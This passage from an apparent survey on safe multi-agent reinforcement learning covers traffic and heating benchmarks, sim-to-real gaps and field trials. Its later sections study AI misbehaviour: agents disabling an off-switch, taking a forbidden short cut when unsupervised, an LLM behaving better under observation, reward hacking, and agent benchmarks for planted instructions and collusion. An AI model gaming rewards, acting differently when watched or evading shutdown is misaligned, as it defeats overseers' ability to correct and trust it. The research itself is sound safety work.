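Researchers can guard against this by changing one thing at a time. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) did so in *Coordination Matters*, using a simulation where agents divide up tasks scattered across a map. They separately varied the map size, the number of tasks and the number of agents, and each change affected coordination differently. A similar study of the heating task could vary the coupling between rooms and their starting temperatures, neither of which Kazemi and colleagues report varying.

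### Reward and violations together

An agent can often avoid violations by doing very little, or earn more reward by taking risks, so a weak method can look good if only its violations or only its reward is reported. Tomilin and colleagues' results across eight tasks at three levels of difficulty show how much the choice of measure matters. They call a method safe on a task if its average cost per episode stays below a fixed limit, which is the expected-cost standard described earlier.

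| Method | How it treats cost | Share of 24 task versions where it was safe | Versions where it earned the most among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOLag | adjusts a penalty during training | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

PPOLag would rank first on safety alone, but it rarely earned the highest reward. P3O did so most often, though it exceeded the limit on more than a quarter of the task versions. Which is better depends on how bad a violation is, so readers need both the reward and safety scores to decide.

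Final scores also don't show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four cost-aware methods on a task where a humanoid robot has to keep below a speed limit. All four met the cost limit by the end, but three had exceeded it along the way, which would matter a great deal if the robot were learning outside a simulator.

Cooperative tasks also need a measure of coordination. In Cardei and colleagues' simulation, when two agents choose the same task, the nearer one keeps it and the other loses a turn. Teams with almost the same total reward differed considerably in how often these conflicts occurred. Adding a penalty for conflicts changed how the agents coordinated but hardly affected their task return. Fewer conflicts don't always mean better coordination, because agents that attempt less also get in each other's way less.

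## From a simulated result to a working controller

Suppose that a set of trained heaters or traffic lights met its specification in nearly every simulated run. Somebody who installs them in a building or on a street will expect about the same there. That expectation rests on four assumptions:

1. The simulator's dynamics match those of the real system.
2. Each agent receives correct information about its neighbours.
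3. The neighbours keep their side of the contract.
4. Results for identical agents in a fixed network carry over to agents that differ from one another and may come and go.

If all four hold, the real system should satisfy the specification about as often as the simulated one did. (The simulated score has sampling error, and the specification may state the wrong goal, but the inference can fail even when the score is exact and the goal is right.)

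### Whether the simulator matches the world

In the heating task, changing only the outdoor temperature can make a successful controller fail. With every heater at a constant setting of 0.395, all sixteen rooms settle at 21.5 degrees if it is −1 degree outdoors. If it is −10 outdoors, the same equation gives 16.5 degrees. Rooms that start at 21.5 then drop below the limit of 17 at step 27, so the setting that succeeds every time in the simulator fails every time at this colder temperature. A heater that responds to temperature could do better, but an agent trained only at −1 degree has had no reason to learn how much extra heat a colder day requires.

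Researchers call the loss of performance under changed conditions the *simulation-to-reality gap*. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, studied it for traffic lights on ten street networks with between 1 and 16 signals, based on locations in Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou. They trained two kinds of learned controller in one simulator, CityFlow, and then ran them in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. With no deliberate mismatch, average travel times in the two simulators differed by at most 19 seconds. They then introduced one type of mismatch at a time:

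- **Observation.** Detectors give noisy counts, fail, or cover only a short stretch of road.
- **Action.** A signal change takes effect late, or the junction's rules forbid it.
- **Transition.** Drivers accelerate, brake and follow one another differently, for example in snow.
- **Reward.** The city judges the lights by emissions, fairness or near-collisions, which the training reward left out.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested 33 settings of these four gaps and tried 18 methods for reducing the damage. The table shows how much average travel time rose for one of the two controllers. Its medians are calculated from results for individual networks, whose travel times in the training simulator ranged from 30 to 355 seconds.

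| Mismatch | Median increase, no mitigation | Range over networks | Median increase with mitigation | What the mitigation does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal changes take effect 20 seconds late | 404 s | 108–2,053 s | 22 s | predicts the traffic at the moment of the change |
| Snow | 218 s | 40–2,069 s | 93 s | estimates how drivers now behave |
| Detectors reach only 50 metres | 133 s | 7–2,219 s | 39 s | reconstructs the true readings |
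| Noisy counts (standard deviation 5) | 64 s | 8–989 s | 22 s | reconstructs the true readings |
| Phases must follow a fixed order (four networks) | 59 s | 55–62 s | 39 s | trains on random rules and blocks forbidden switches |
| Each detector fails with probability 20% | 48 s | 7–333 s | 59 s | reconstructs the true readings |

Delayed signal changes harmed performance most and were also the easiest problem to correct. The controllers decide every 10 seconds, so with a 20-second delay two earlier decisions are always waiting to take effect. A policy based only on the current queues doesn't account for those decisions. The successful methods use a learned model to predict the traffic after the pending changes take effect, then choose an action for that situation. At the single junction in Tempe, the delay raised average travel time from 143 to 516 seconds, and prediction reduced it to 167.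 Training under the delay without prediction left it at 509. The max-pressure rule, which isn't learned, took 567 seconds under the same delay, so the difficulty comes from reacting to out-of-date information.

Prediction helped less elsewhere. At the single junction in Hangzhou, it cut the increase only from 243 to 213 seconds.

Detector failures did the least damage of any mismatch in the table, and the methods meant to mitigate them increased the damage. When each detector in Tempe had a 50% chance of failing, the original controller lost 12 seconds, while the six mitigation methods lost between 90 and 342. The severity of a mismatch is therefore a poor guide to how much of the loss engineers can recover. Al Rafi and colleagues found that the more successful methods usually estimated what had changed, while methods that tried to make the policy insensitive to change recovered less.

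Some failures were sudden. These are the average travel times at the single junction in Bullhead City, in seconds:

| Conditions in SUMO | Learned controller | After mitigation | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | 127 | – | 183 |
| Lightly loaded vehicles | 132 | 128 | 207 |
| Heavily loaded vehicles | 176 | 130 | 236 |
| Rain | 2,147 | 131 | 208 |
| Snow | 2,187 | 143 | 223 |

The learned controller comfortably beat fixed timing in dry weather, but in rain it let only 95 vehicles through in an hour, compared with about 1,300 after mitigation. The other learned controller took 141 seconds in the same rain, so the collapse may be a fault of one trained policy. Al Rafi and colleagues used a single seed throughout, so their results can't show how common such policies are. The failure still matters in practice because a city would also install a single policy, and this one would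 have done very well in dry-weather tests.

Without a shield, the junction ignored any request for a forbidden phase change and kept its current phase. Under one set of rules in Tempe, the original controller requested 255 forbidden changes in an hour, and travel time reached 1,007 seconds. Retraining on randomly chosen rules cut this to 164 seconds, and adding a shield that substituted the best permitted phase cut it only to 161, so nearly all the improvement came from retraining. On the three-junction network in Bullhead City, adding a shield to one retrained controller raised the increase in travel time from 32 to 448 seconds. The shield prevented every forbidden request, but a permitted phase can still be bad for traffic.

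Only one of the three methods for addressing the reward gap improved on the original policy. It estimated the city's priorities from trial runs, and it could not do worse than the original policy because it kept that policy as an option. The other two methods did worse than no mitigation. Al Rafi and colleagues also had to correct their fairness measure, which gave a gridlocked junction a good score because the junction served every approach equally badly.

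A city can measure the delay in its signal cabinets, observe its drivers and put both into the simulator before training. The case for such careful simulation is convincing for delays, which are easy to measure and which prediction handles fairly well. It is weaker for weather and driver behaviour, where no method helped on every network. Several of the methods also used 100 one-hour runs in the stand-in for the real world, which on a street would mean 100 hours of traffic under a controller that is still learning.

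The study can't show how large the gap is on an actual street, because its "real" environment is also a simulator. It has no pedestrians and almost no crashes, since SUMO turns would-be collisions at junctions into emergency stops. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore counted near-collisions between a vehicle and the one ahead of it, which leaves out conflicts between crossing streams of traffic.

Travel time is also a different measure from a queue limit, although a delay in changing the light can easily break a limit too. Suppose the limit is 20 cars, and an agent asks for green when 16 are waiting and cars arrive at 0.3 per second. The queue stays below the limit if the light changes at once, but if the change takes 20 seconds, six more cars arrive and the queue reaches 22.

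### Whether the agents receive correct readings

Each agent in the traffic task needs information on whether its neighbours' queues exceed 10 or 20 cars. A simulator can supply this exactly, but ordinary road detectors often can't. At the density of a standing queue in LightSim, 20 cars in one lane take up 133 metres. According to the handbooks that Al Rafi and colleagues consulted, wire loops in the road cover up to about 35 metres, or 5 cars, and video detectors about 60 metres, or 9 cars. Even the longest special-purpose designs approach only 100 metres, or 15 cars. A detector at the stop line therefore couldn't distinguish a queue of 19 from one of 25. A second detector further back could. The system could also count cars entering and leaving the block, but counting errors would add up.

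Detectors also fail often. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 loop detectors on freeways. One detector in four never produced any data, and the others lost an average of 29% of their readings.

A failed detector can help cause a violation and also keep it from being recorded. At the single junction in Cologne, when each detector had a 70% chance of failing, vehicles under one of the mitigated controllers took 981 seconds on average, compared with 42 for the original policy in the training simulator. About 800 vehicles got through instead of 2,000. The reported average queue was still 0, probably because it came from the same detectors, which read zero when they fail. A monitor that used those readings to check "the queue is at most 20" would probably have recorded a success. The true queue was available in the simulator, but a city would need a separate source, such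 as cameras or travel times from vehicles.

Errors in a few agents' readings can also make a whole team less safe. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied teams trained to limit a safety cost. They found that small errors in the observations of a few agents could raise that cost substantially while the reward stayed close to normal, so an operator who watches only the reward could miss the problem. They also proved an upper limit on the increase, which grows in proportion to the size of the errors and the square of the number of affected agents. The errors were chosen to do harm, so random sensor faults of the same size would usually raise the safety cost less.

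Designers can allow for bad readings in advance if they accept a weaker guarantee. In the earlier example of a traffic light that either keeps or switches its colour, a wrong label could reduce the success probability from 0.93 to 0.85. If the labels are often wrong, the agent does better to ignore them and accept a guarantee of 0.90. If a sensor is partly reliable, designers can also let the imaginary opponent in training choose any reading that the sensor could plausibly give. The bound then covers those errors, but not kinds of failure that the designers didn't anticipate.

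### Whether the neighbours keep their promises

In the model, the assume-guarantee theorem covers the case where an agent fails to meet its guarantee, because any agent's failure already counts as a failure of the network. In a real building, however, the other rooms still need heating after one heater breaks. A trained agent's neighbour may also be untrained, such as a junction that another authority runs on a fixed plan.

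The published heating equation shows how far one failure can spread. Suppose all sixteen rooms start at 18 degrees and every heater runs at the constant setting of 0.395, except for one that is broken and gives no heat. The temperatures settle as follows:

| Distance from the broken heater | Final temperature |
|---|---|
| same room | 18.6 °C |
| 1 room | 19.6 °C |
| 2 rooms | 20.3 °C |
| 3 rooms | 20.7 °C |
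| 4 rooms | 20.9 °C |

Every room stays within the permitted range of 17 to 23 degrees. But each room must also reach 21 degrees at least once, and the rooms in the table never get warmer than the temperatures listed there. One broken heater therefore keeps at least nine of the sixteen rooms, counting both directions around the ring, from reaching 21 degrees. With all the heaters working, every room would have reached 21 degrees within 24 steps.

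The team could prevent this. If the rooms on either side of the broken heater warmed up to 22.2 degrees, which is allowed and within their heaters' power, the cold room would reach 21.1. But Kazemi and colleagues' method gives an agent no reason to learn this response, because each agent is responsible only for its own room and, as noted earlier, never trains with a neighbour that has broken its promise.

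This division of labour can be defended, because a contract makes it clear which component failed and so which one to repair. That seems reasonable for heating, where a technician can come the next morning. It is less satisfactory where a failure spreads faster than anybody can repair it. A traffic queue that grows past its limit may block the junction behind it within minutes, and the agent there then faces a situation it has never encountered.

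One remedy is to add a second, weaker contract for emergencies. For example, a room's contract might guarantee a temperature between 17 and 23 degrees even if one neighbour's heater is off, without guaranteeing that the room reaches 21. The designer would train the agents for this contract and check it separately, with an opponent that may switch off a neighbouring heater. In the example, the constant setting already satisfies this weaker contract. Testing is simple, since a researcher can disable one agent at a time in the simulator and record how many others fail.

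### Whether the results carry over to unlike agents and changing teams

Copying one heating policy to all sixteen rooms works only if the rooms are alike, and real rooms differ. If one room in the ring lost heat to the outdoors twice as fast as the others, perhaps because it is on a corner, it would settle at 19.2 degrees under the constant setting that suits the rest. If every room started at 18 degrees, that room would never reach 21. A policy trained separately for that room could fix this by using more power, but a copied policy might not.

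Building networks and road networks also change over time. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions that deployments often break: a fixed number of agents, central access to information, simultaneous action, stable goals and familiar partners. The paper points out that calling a method "scalable" or "robust" doesn't specify which of these assumptions it still needs. A "scalable" method may handle more agents but still need them all to be alike and to act simultaneously. A "robust" policy may tolerate random noise but fail when a partner follows a different convention.

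Larger versions of the heating ring have up to 1,000 rooms, but the rooms are still identical, all the heaters act at the same moment, and no room joins or leaves. Success in these simulations is weak evidence that a controller would work in a building with fifty different rooms.

Acting in step matters because simulated temperatures can change sharply between steps. In the earlier example of rooms that almost swap temperatures at every step, a report that arrives one step late may give 17 degrees when the true temperature is 22.8. Real rooms change much more slowly, so in this respect the simulated task is harder than controlling a building.

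Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what changes, when it changes, how much retraining is allowed and what counts as success. They don't require every method to handle every change. For the traffic task, a researcher might close one road after training, allow no retraining and report how often the remaining queues stay within 20 cars.

Cooperation is harder still with partners the designer doesn't control. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which the designer controls only some agents and the others may be unknown and vary from one episode to the next. It divides a team's value into a part that comes from cooperation among the controlled agents alone and a part that involves at least one uncontrolled agent. Ordinary cooperative training deals only with the first part, because it assumes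 that the designer controls every agent. The paper's methods assign each controlled agent a value that reflects both parts. In tests on adapted versions of two benchmarks, one of them the StarCraft battles, the trained agents learned faster and worked better with unfamiliar teammates.

Those tests measured the team's reward. A higher average reward with strangers doesn't show that a safety formula holds with them, just as a low average cost doesn't rule out bad runs.

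An agent trained against every neighbour its contract permits can be deployed without specifying which of them it will have. If the owner replaces a heater with a different model, the rooms next door need no retraining as long as the new heater satisfies the old one's contract. Only the new heater needs training, and its success probability replaces the old one's in the product bound. Independent Q-learning provides no comparable guarantee.

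The advantage disappears when the change affects an agent's own dynamics. Closing a road changes how cars turn at the junctions on either side, and so changes the local game that the agents there trained for. Adding a door between two rooms changes how heat moves between them, which has the same effect on the heating agents. Someone then has to recognise that the old guarantee no longer applies, since this can't be seen from the policy.

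### Field trials

A trial in a real building or on a real street tests all of these assumptions together. A few such trials exist for heating. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller run the heat pump of an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana, for a month. For another month, they used model predictive control, a standard method, which planned ahead using a model of the house that engineers had fitted beforehand.

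| | Learned controller | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved compared with a constant thermostat setting | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.6–38.3% | 4.4–30.9% |
| Comfort | three complaints, house kept cooler | acceptable |
| Estimated control work for a new house | about 2 days | about 5 days |

The learned controller used slightly less energy, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the trial doesn't show which controller saves more. The difference in comfort is easier to interpret. One complaint came while the learned controller was still adapting to the house, and two came around the middle of the month.

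Several safeguards stayed in place. Once an hour, the controller sent the thermostat a target temperature, rounded to the nearest half degree, and the manufacturer's control system operated the heat pump. The controller planned within fixed limits on electric power. It also began by imitating records of an existing controller, so it did not start with random actions in someone's home.

The thermostat also created a mismatch of the kind Al Rafi and colleagues studied. The controller planned in terms of electric power, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures, so the house did not necessarily carry out the plan. Mulayim and colleagues list this among the main difficulties, along with finding a safe starting policy. Their original learning method did not work in the house, and they had to modify it substantially. They also describe an earlier comparison in a commercial test building, where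 failures often came from communication errors between programs rather than from the control methods.

This controller learned from past data and from the house itself, without a simulator, so its month of operation is not direct evidence about policies trained in simulation. Mulayim and colleagues found four earlier residential tests of reinforcement learning, lasting 43 days in total, and three of them used controllers trained in a simulator. The longest test used a policy trained in simulation and ran for 30 days in 2025 in a residential unit of a demonstration building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. The policy saved 26–32% of energy compared with a measured baseline, without a loss of comfort.

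These trials fall well short of showing that a ring of cooperating heaters will meet its specification. They measured energy, cost and comfort, but none reported the probability of satisfying a specification. Even 30 days without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to one day in ten. As Mulayim and colleagues describe them, the trials each tested one controller, not a team of agents that had to meet guarantees to one another.

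Larger buildings have seen more trials, but most of that work is also done in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the studies they examined had applied reinforcement learning in a real building. They blamed the time and data that training takes, weak guarantees of security and robustness, and poor transfer to other buildings.

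Recent work on traffic lights is still done in simulation, but under more realistic conditions. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a real road with seven junctions and compares learned agents with the timing plans in use there, which ran on software versions of the signal controllers. At the measured traffic volumes, the agents did better across all movements combined. In the main afternoon direction, which the existing plan favours, travel times were about the same. The agents also coped with traffic that was 5% heavier or 10% lighter, but these are milder tests than rain or a 20-second delay.

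*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses all eight phases of an ordinary American signal controller. Its learned controller reduced average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned conventional controller that adjusts its green times to passing cars. The paper still lists several obstacles to field use, including limited testing under changing demand. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller had 46.3% less delay than fixed timing and 34.4% less than a controller that responds to passing cars. That test used realistic traffic volumes but only one isolated junction, so it could not show what happens when a neighbouring junction's controller breaks a promise.

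Some researchers connect a policy to a commercial signal controller while the traffic remains simulated. This intermediate step can reveal late signal changes and forbidden requests before anybody installs the policy, but it can't show how real drivers and pedestrians will respond to the lights.

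## Safety problems these tasks leave out

In the grid, heating and traffic tasks, a researcher writes the safety requirement, treats it as correct and can check it at every step of a run. Late signal changes, faulty detectors and broken heaters make the requirement harder to meet, but not wrong. The tasks therefore leave out four other safety problems.

These tasks can't test what happens when the objective is wrong, because they have no other standard to judge it by. In the traffic task, a run that keeps to the queue limit scores 1, even though a queue limit is a poor stand-in for road safety. Side effects can't lower a team's score either. In the heating task, once every room has visited the 21–22 degree band, the team gets the same score whether it holds the building just above 17 degrees or just below 23, although by the published equation the warmer choice takes a third more heat.

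The agents' aims can't conflict with the team's, because one researcher trained them all on parts of the same requirement. The agents also can't behave well only during tests, because nothing they observe distinguishes a test from real use.

Shields and contracts would still offer some protection against an uncooperative or deceptive agent. A shield blocks a forbidden move whatever the agent's goal, and an agent's local guarantee holds as long as its neighbours keep their promises, regardless of their motives. A score from 1,000 simulated runs gives no such protection, since an agent that recognised the test could pass it and then act differently. But shields and contracts cover only what is in the formula, so they don't help when the formula is wrong or incomplete.

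Even in these tasks, a specification can leave out a safety requirement. The printed formulas for the swap task of Kazemi and colleagues omit collisions. The grid has only twelve cells, so a careful reader can notice the gap.

### Agents scored by a function they cannot see

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used equally small worlds to study wrong objectives, a problem the cooperative tasks leave out. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells with one learning agent. The agent learns from a reward function $R$, but the researchers judge it by a performance function $R^*$, which represents what the designer wanted and which the agent never sees. If the two functions are the same, Leike and colleagues call the task a robustness problem, as with a lava lake whose edge moves between training and testing. If the functions differ, they call it a specification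 problem. They trained A2C and Rainbow, two standard algorithms at the time, for a million steps on each grid.

| Specification problem | What the reward pays for | What the hidden score adds | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | reaching a goal past a tile that halts half of all runs | only runs without a halt count | A2C pressed a button that disables the halt, Rainbow did not |
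| Side effects | reaching a goal behind a box | a penalty for pushing the box where nobody can move it back | both ignored whether the box could go back |
| Absent supervisor | reaching a goal, minus 30 for a short cut if a supervisor is present | the 30-point penalty always applies | both took the short cut when the supervisor was away |
| Boat race | entering arrow tiles in the right direction | only net progress around the track counts | both moved back and forth |
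| Tomato watering | tomatoes that look watered | only tomatoes that are watered count | both used a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |

In the boat race, a small flaw in the reward lets an agent match the score for a lap without completing one. The track is a ring of eight cells with an arrow on every second one. The agent earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 for each step, so a lap earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$. An agent that steps on and off a single arrow tile for eight steps also earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$.

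Leike and colleagues expected these failures, since neither algorithm had any way to learn about $R^*$. They also discuss the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a rule it has never seen. They answer that real designers will end up in this position, and that such errors don't correct themselves. Training can teach an agent to handle moving lava better because doing so earns more reward, but an agent with a faulty reward gains nothing by correcting the fault.

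A temporal-logic formula could have prevented the failure in the boat race. "Visit the four arrows in order, again and again" rules out stepping back and forth, even if whoever writes it doesn't foresee that trick. The tomato task is harder because the labels are false. "The tomatoes always look watered" is true for an agent with a bucket over its head, much as a queue limit appears to hold when failed detectors read zero. In the box task, somebody has to realise that the box matters, and then existing tools can enforce the condition. The return-route requirement in Pressure Plate, the task with doors and plates that Adalat and colleagues used, already forbids getting into a position with no way back.

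Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated these tests with language models that read the grid as text. They told the models which actions were available but not what the goal was. In the absent-supervisor grid, all four models preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. Any agent that always takes the short cut has a gap of about 15, because the visible reward leaves out a 30-point penalty in half of the runs, so the gap alone does not show that the model behaves worse when the supervisor is absent.

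Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. One with 14 billion parameters reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. The gap is again 15, but the behaviour must have been different. If a supervisor is present in half of the runs, a policy that always takes the short cut can average at most $50 - 15 = 35$ on the visible reward. To reach 40, the model must often have avoided the short cut when the supervisor was present. This is a small example of an agent learning to behave better under observation, although training stopped before it had converged.

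Some good scores were accidental. One model did very well on the off-switch grid because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Some bad scores were also misleading. One model scored −9 on the boat race, but when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, its hidden score rose to 22, out of a maximum of about 45, so a large part of its failure came from not knowing the task.

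### Flawed rewards in simulated traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this problem in larger simulations of highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them and measured the true reward those agents earned. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks.

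One study of flawed rewards uses a traffic task without traffic lights. The agents drive a few of the cars, and in one version they have to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true objective combines short journey times with gentle acceleration, and one flawed reward replaces journey time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

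Holding one car still can raise the average speed of all the cars. Suppose ten cars travel at 25 metres per second, and letting an eleventh car in slows everybody to 22. The average speed is then 22. If the eleventh car never moves, the average is higher, at $(10 \times 25 + 0)/11 = 22.7$, even though one driver never reaches their destination.

Five of the nine flawed rewards lowered the true reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly once the learner passed some level of capability. In the Atari game, though, larger networks generally did better on the true score as well. So a flawed reward isn't always dangerous, but tests on a weak learner may not reveal whether it is.

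Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

One of the nine flawed rewards covers too small an area, because it counts speed only near the merge. Formal requirements can have the same fault. For example, a queue limit in Coogan and colleagues' traffic model leaves out the cars turned away at the edge of the network.

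*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the merging task and the tomato grid to define reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A stand-in reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Average speed is a reasonable stand-in because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down once a car parks permanently on the ramp. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on the stand-in produces a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy. The paper's remedy penalises the agent for entering situations that the base policy rarely encounters, and it improved the true reward in every environment tested.

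Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. This resembles the assume-guarantee game, except that the opponent chooses the objective instead of the neighbour's behaviour. They prove that the improvement in true reward over the base policy is at least

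$$r\,p \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, $p$ is the increase in the stand-in reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the situations the new policy encounters differ from those of the base policy. Both rewards are in standard deviations under the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, $p = 0.6$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the bound is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the stand-in reward has improved but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true reward has. With $r = 0.9$ and the other values unchanged, the guaranteed improvement is 0.19.

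Across five environments, this method had better worst-case results than the remedy of Laidlaw and colleagues. But its guarantee depends on $r$, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward. The designer no longer has to assume that the objective is right, but still has to assume that its error is limited.

Writing constraints instead of rewards doesn't avoid the difficulty because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, the designer then has to get the constraints right. Adding a penalty for each newly discovered trick can also backfire. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that when researchers penalised the detectable tricks, the trained policies used undetectable ones at a high rate.

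### Tests for groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent can run code, send emails or make payments, and several agents can divide up a job by exchanging messages. Researchers have built many tests for such systems. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 of them and sorted them by the source of the danger:

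| Source of danger | Tests |
|---|---|
| Malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other data | 13 |
| Interaction between agents | 9 |
| Incentives in the task, such as a target that is easier to hit by breaking a rule | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| Harmful requests from the user | 4 |

Many of these tests therefore address problems that the three small tasks exclude. However, 24 of the 40 tests report safety without task performance, including six of the nine that focus on interaction between agents. An agent that refuses every request would do very well on such a test, just as agents in a grid world can avoid all collisions by staying still.

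Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 44 evaluations of multi-agent systems. All report or vary who is in the group, but membership stays fixed in 42. How the agents coordinate is covered in 39, and who can talk to whom in 38. Missing baselines are a problem here too. In 21 of the evaluations, the attack would also make sense against a single agent, but only six include a single-agent run for comparison. The other 15 can show that a team is vulnerable, but not whether being a team made any difference.

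The choice of test can reverse the verdict. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four tests. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often it obeys malicious instructions planted in its data. ODCV-Bench measures how often it breaks rules to meet a performance target. Here are four of the models, with higher numbers meaning less safe:

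| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Li and colleagues conclude that the rankings agree no better than random ones would.

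Some of this disagreement is harmless. Refusing a criminal request and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking for both. The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more worrying because both test planted instructions. Three models, including the first two in the table, failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Ten of the twelve models never failed on InjecAgent, so it can hardly rank them, and anyone who had run only that test would have judged all ten safe against planted instructions.

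### What carries over from the small tasks

Joint constraints matter at least as much for language models as for robots on a grid. Yang and colleagues cite work in which harmless fragments of a prompt became harmful when combined, much as two safe moves can together cause a collision. In a test described by Li and colleagues, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally coordinated team, so checking each agent separately would miss part of the risk.

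Contracts and run-time checks carry over when the rule concerns recognisable events. "No payment without approval" is an ordinary safety property,

$$\Box\,(\text{payment} \rightarrow \text{approved}),$$

and a small automaton can check it from a log of the agents' actions without any model of how they think. One of the tests that Li and colleagues reviewed, ST-WebAgentBench, attaches explicit policies of this general kind to 375 web tasks. The share of tasks that agents completed within the policies was less than two-thirds of the share they completed overall. That gap would be invisible in a score for completion alone.

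A monitor still needs access to the relevant events. In AgentLeak, a test of privacy in multi-agent systems, an audit of final outputs missed 41.7% of violations because private data also leaked through messages between agents. Yang and colleagues add that blocking one route leaves others open, and that stopping an attack doesn't remove false information already stored in shared memory.

The proofs are much harder to transfer to language models. To build a shield, a program needs a list of states and the possible successors of each. A message between language models can be almost any text, so no useful list exists. A monitor can often refuse a payment without such a list, but it can't prove that refusing is safe. If the agents have already cancelled a customer's old insurance, blocking payment for the new policy may leave the customer uninsured.

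The product bound also needs a fixed set of components with known connections, but a language-model agent may create new agents partway through a job. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report from Kimi's developer of teams of up to 300 agents taking 4,000 coordinated steps. Zhang extends the standard model of cooperating agents to let agents appear and disappear, but intends the extended model for organising research and auditing systems. It doesn't supply the transition probabilities that a bound would require.

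There is also no agreed formula to prove. Most of the 40 tests use fixed scoring rules, but those rules are specific to each test. An instruction such as "Complete the project without doing anything the client would object to" has no set of labels that everyone would accept.

### Exact guarantees and missing failures

Researchers who favour small tasks can argue that proving a guarantee and comparing methods fairly are possible only with an exact requirement and a complete model. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows how an exact solution can help. In a small grid with pits, an agent learned to jump into a pit both when doing so earned 5 points and when it earned 20. The exact solution showed that jumping was the best choice only at 20 points, and that at 5 the agent had learned badly. The experimenters had at first mistaken the 5-point case for reward hacking, and might never have noticed the error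 without the exact solution.

The opposing view is that these tasks omit the failures that matter most in capable systems. The strongest evidence is the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found. If a failure appears only when the learner is capable enough to find the loophole, success with a small learner is little evidence that a larger one will succeed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that large models rarely fail outright in this situation and instead learn to look good under evaluation, which researchers would rely on for reassurance.

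Both arguments are sound. Small size makes the proofs possible, but the failures are missing because the requirement is assumed to be correct. AI Safety Gridworlds is also small, yet it contains many of these failures. Colosseum, another test that Li and colleagues describe, gives language-model agents shared allocation problems to test for secret collusion. A language model could not detect collusion reliably by reading the agents' messages, so the test also measures how far the team's result falls short of the best possible one, which requires a problem with a known solution. The claim that exact tasks are useful is therefore better supported than the claim that a correct requirement can be taken for granted.

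A small experiment could test how much the omission matters. A researcher could give the traffic agents their usual queue limit, score them on pedestrian crossing time, which the agents do not observe, and repeat the training with larger and larger networks. If crossing times got worse as queue scores improved, better performance on the written requirement would be making the unwritten problem worse. If crossing times stayed the same, there would be less reason to worry about this effect, at least for this kind of system.

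Researchers could also test whether results on small tasks predict results for teams of language-model agents. They could use the grid to rank several methods of enforcing contracts, apply the same methods to the agent teams, and compare violation rates at equal levels of task completion. Similar rankings would support using small tasks to choose between methods.

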